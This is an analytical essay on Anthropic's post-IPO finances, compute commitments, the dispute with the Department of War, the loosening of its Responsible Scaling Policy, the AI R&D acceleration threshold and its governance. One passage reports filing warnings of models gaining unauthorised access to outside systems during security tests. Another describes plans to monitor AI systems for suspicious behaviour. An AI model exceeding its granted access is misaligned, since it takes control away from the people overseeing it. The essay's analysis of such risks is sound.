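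By 4 December the share price implied a valuation of about $2.2 trillion, or 27 times October's run rate, the same ratio as in February. Buyers at that price need rapid growth to continue. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the returns from buying at a $2 trillion valuation if Anthropic matched the best ten years of Alphabet, Google's parent, after 2027. If revenue in 2027 were $193 billion, which assumes the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the S-1, a buyer would earn 11% to 14% a year over the decade. If the third-quarter slowdown continued and revenue were $82 billion, the buyer would earn less than the 5% available on US government bonds. The lower scenario looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic would reach $82 billion in 2027 with almost no growth from October's run rate.

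### $895 billion of compute commitments

To avoid the high cost of short-term compute, Anthropic has booked capacity years ahead. The amended S-1 of 2 November lists purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reported that the total had risen to $900.9 billion eight days later.

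Of these payments, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

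Anthropic could cancel some of these contracts if demand fell short. Tully examined seven of them, worth a total of $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that value, or $441 billion. Some agreements also require a minimum payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

If sales stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year, the first year's commitments would leave about $11 billion for salaries, the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales and everything else, which is less than Anthropic spent on these in the first nine months of 2026. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, $35 billion more than annual revenue would be at that rate. To keep compute at the same share of revenue as in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need sales of roughly $240 billion a year over that period, three times October's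 run rate.

Anthropic has enough money to survive a bad year or two. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more before fees. But Ortutay expects it to run through its cash quickly unless it raises more, and it already has $6.2 billion of debt.

Rolfes estimated that his valuation of Anthropic would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. The listed commitments come to about $450 billion by then, though payments not included in that total could take spending past $600 billion. An 11% fall seems small for such a failure. Idle capacity would also reduce the margin on each sale, and in the analysis of the $965 billion valuation, a gross margin below 35% cut the company's fair value by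 70% to 81%.

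## What the growth did to Anthropic's safety commitments and the AI race

Anthropic's compute commitments could badly squeeze its margins if demand slowed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). These commitments also make it more expensive to turn away a customer or hold back a model. The founders' case for selling products can now be tested against what Anthropic did when safety and sales conflicted, and how its success affected other labs.

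### When safety and sales conflicted

The most public conflict was with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the department would accept no restrictions. The department threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either use. The company had served the US military since June 2024 and did not object to military work in general.

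The department confirmed the designation in a letter of 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only when they used Claude directly in contracts with the department, so the vast majority were unaffected. But Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, estimated in court that month that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Both statements can be right, because a cautious contractor might drop Claude in its non-military work too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

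Courts have so far reached different conclusions about parallel designations made under different laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

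On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the department had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

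This refusal is the best evidence that commercial success can make a safety lab more independent. A company that depended on government contracts could hardly have refused. But the founders had also expected a frontier lab to have more influence over governments, and in this case the government punished Anthropic instead of listening to it.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic had nothing else to sell when it withheld the first Claude in 2022, but this time it had a full range of products, and its sales kept growing quickly. The restriction therefore showed some restraint, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if caution threatened most of its sales. Limiting access may also have suited Anthropic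 because it was short of computing power.

The 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue that came from rule-breaking customers is harder to interpret. The figure covers breaches of commercial terms as well as usage policies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so some of the breaches may not have been dangerous. It also leaves out any violations that Anthropic missed. Still, stricter enforcement would reduce Anthropic's sales, which gives the company a financial reason to be lenient. That reason is weaker when compute is scarce, because removing one customer frees capacity to serve another.

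### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties safety measures to what models can do, and its early versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within about eight months. This is some evidence for the hoped-for "race to the top", although governments were also asking for such frameworks at the time.

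Anthropic relaxed some details of its safety commitments before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under one of its security standards, saying that the threats the standard covered did not depend on such insiders.

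The revision of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demand for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control is now mostly a recommendation, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It publishes its own targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

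Suppose Anthropic develops a model that could double the speed of AI progress, but cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. Under the earlier policy, it would have had to stop until it had adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. But if OpenAI were three months behind and could not make the argument either, Anthropic could go ahead. It would have to publish a report explaining why the benefits justified the risks. If Anthropic relied heavily on the comparison with OpenAI, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report.

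Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change. It argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed politics. Firstpost quotes its complaint that policymakers had shifted towards competitiveness and growth while safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

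Semafor reported the revision as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, and that description is fair. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop. Anthropic replies that stopping alone would have made nobody safer. It cites rivals' progress, not lost sales, and no public evidence shows that sales decided the matter. But competition and sales are hard to separate, because a lab that stops training soon has an inferior product. Anthropic writes in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

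One threshold in the revised policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In the version that applied in November, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed between filings. On 26 October Anthropic stated in the S-1 that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before the listing, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

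A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both assessments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic may have been close to the threshold for months. In August it said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the August report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most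 of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) objects that Anthropic was less sure in private, where it wrote that exceeding a factor of two "seems plausible".

Anthropic can keep training once the threshold is met. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports open to outside review. These measures are substantial if Anthropic carries them out.

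### Who can put safety before profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore put safety first, but the law does not require it, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

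Control of Anthropic depends on five classes of shares. The company sets them out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Lichtenberg (2026) explains them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and other investors | one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
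| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires them |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters only |

Public shareholders cannot replace the board or outvote the founders, so they cannot directly force Anthropic to favour profit. The founders keep their voting majority even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

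The founders still have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

The trust is supposed to be the disinterested check on them. In October 2026 its four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

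Many ordinary safety decisions don't need the trust's approval. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve risk reports, unless a report's argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and only has to consult the trust. In practice, Anthropic's willingness to give up profit depends mostly on its founders.

Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of playing down danger in the S-1. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats aligning AI with human intentions as an ordinary technical problem, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted investors to see it as a normal company with a big mission.

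The filing's risk warnings take up about 94 of its more than 300 pages. Nolan notes that they include "existential risks to society" and cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. By November Anthropic was warning that it might lose sight of parts of its own AI development in ways that humans would struggle to understand or control. But companies list risks at length partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the page count doesn't refute Mowshowitz's complaint about emphasis.

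Anthropic lists its legal fight with the Department of War among the risks to investors. It also warns that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, could lose morale or leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values. Because Anthropic needs its staff to build its models, they may restrain it more effectively than outside shareholders can.

### Revenue, compute and the pace of progress

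A lab's revenue buys computing power, which helps it build stronger models, which bring in more revenue. Anthropic's sales contributed little to this cycle while investors were paying for most of its compute. By the second quarter of 2026, sales were enough to pay for its compute twice over, even though compute costs had grown to about $5.6 billion a quarter.

Stronger models do seem to bring in revenue, but how much depends on how they compare with rivals' models. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers disliking several Opus models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's sales allow it to move faster, and the risk of losing customers gives it a reason to do so.

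The best evidence of how fast Anthropic was moving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

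The estimate rests largely on an index that combines benchmark results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

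As *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises, METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, though they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic did not speed up because its revenue bought more computing power.

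Revenue could still have sped up Anthropic's research in other ways. Running Claude as a research assistant also takes computing power, which revenue could help pay for, and the coding skills that Anthropic developed for paying customers are useful to its own researchers. But rapid sales growth and rapid research progress may both result largely from better coding models, so the fact that they happened together does not show how much slower the research would have been with lower sales.

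The effect on other labs is also uncertain. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on businesses, and noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. OpenAI cut prices and focused more on agents after Anthropic overtook it. Competition with Anthropic probably influenced those choices, but both companies were also competing with Google and others, and nobody can observe how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic.

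Anthropic's reasons for changing its safety policy still strengthen the critics' case. If a lab cannot risk stopping while competitors are "blazing ahead", OpenAI can now cite Anthropic as a reason not to stop.

Dario Amodei now argues that labs should slow down together. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would require outside tests and evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other labs do not, but that it wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

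Amodei opposes a general pause. His position fits his view that a safety lab should stay at the frontier, but it also suits Anthropic financially, since in a long pause the company would owe billions of dollars for capacity it had less use for. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to their own advantage. Compliance would be easier for a company as rich as Anthropic than for a new competitor. But the waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would restrain the leading labs first and give others time to catch up.

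On 24 November, five days after the listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their best internal models could be released safely. Some believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Withholding these models would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not end the race, because Anthropic could keep selling its older models and use the proceeds to run the stronger ones on its own research.
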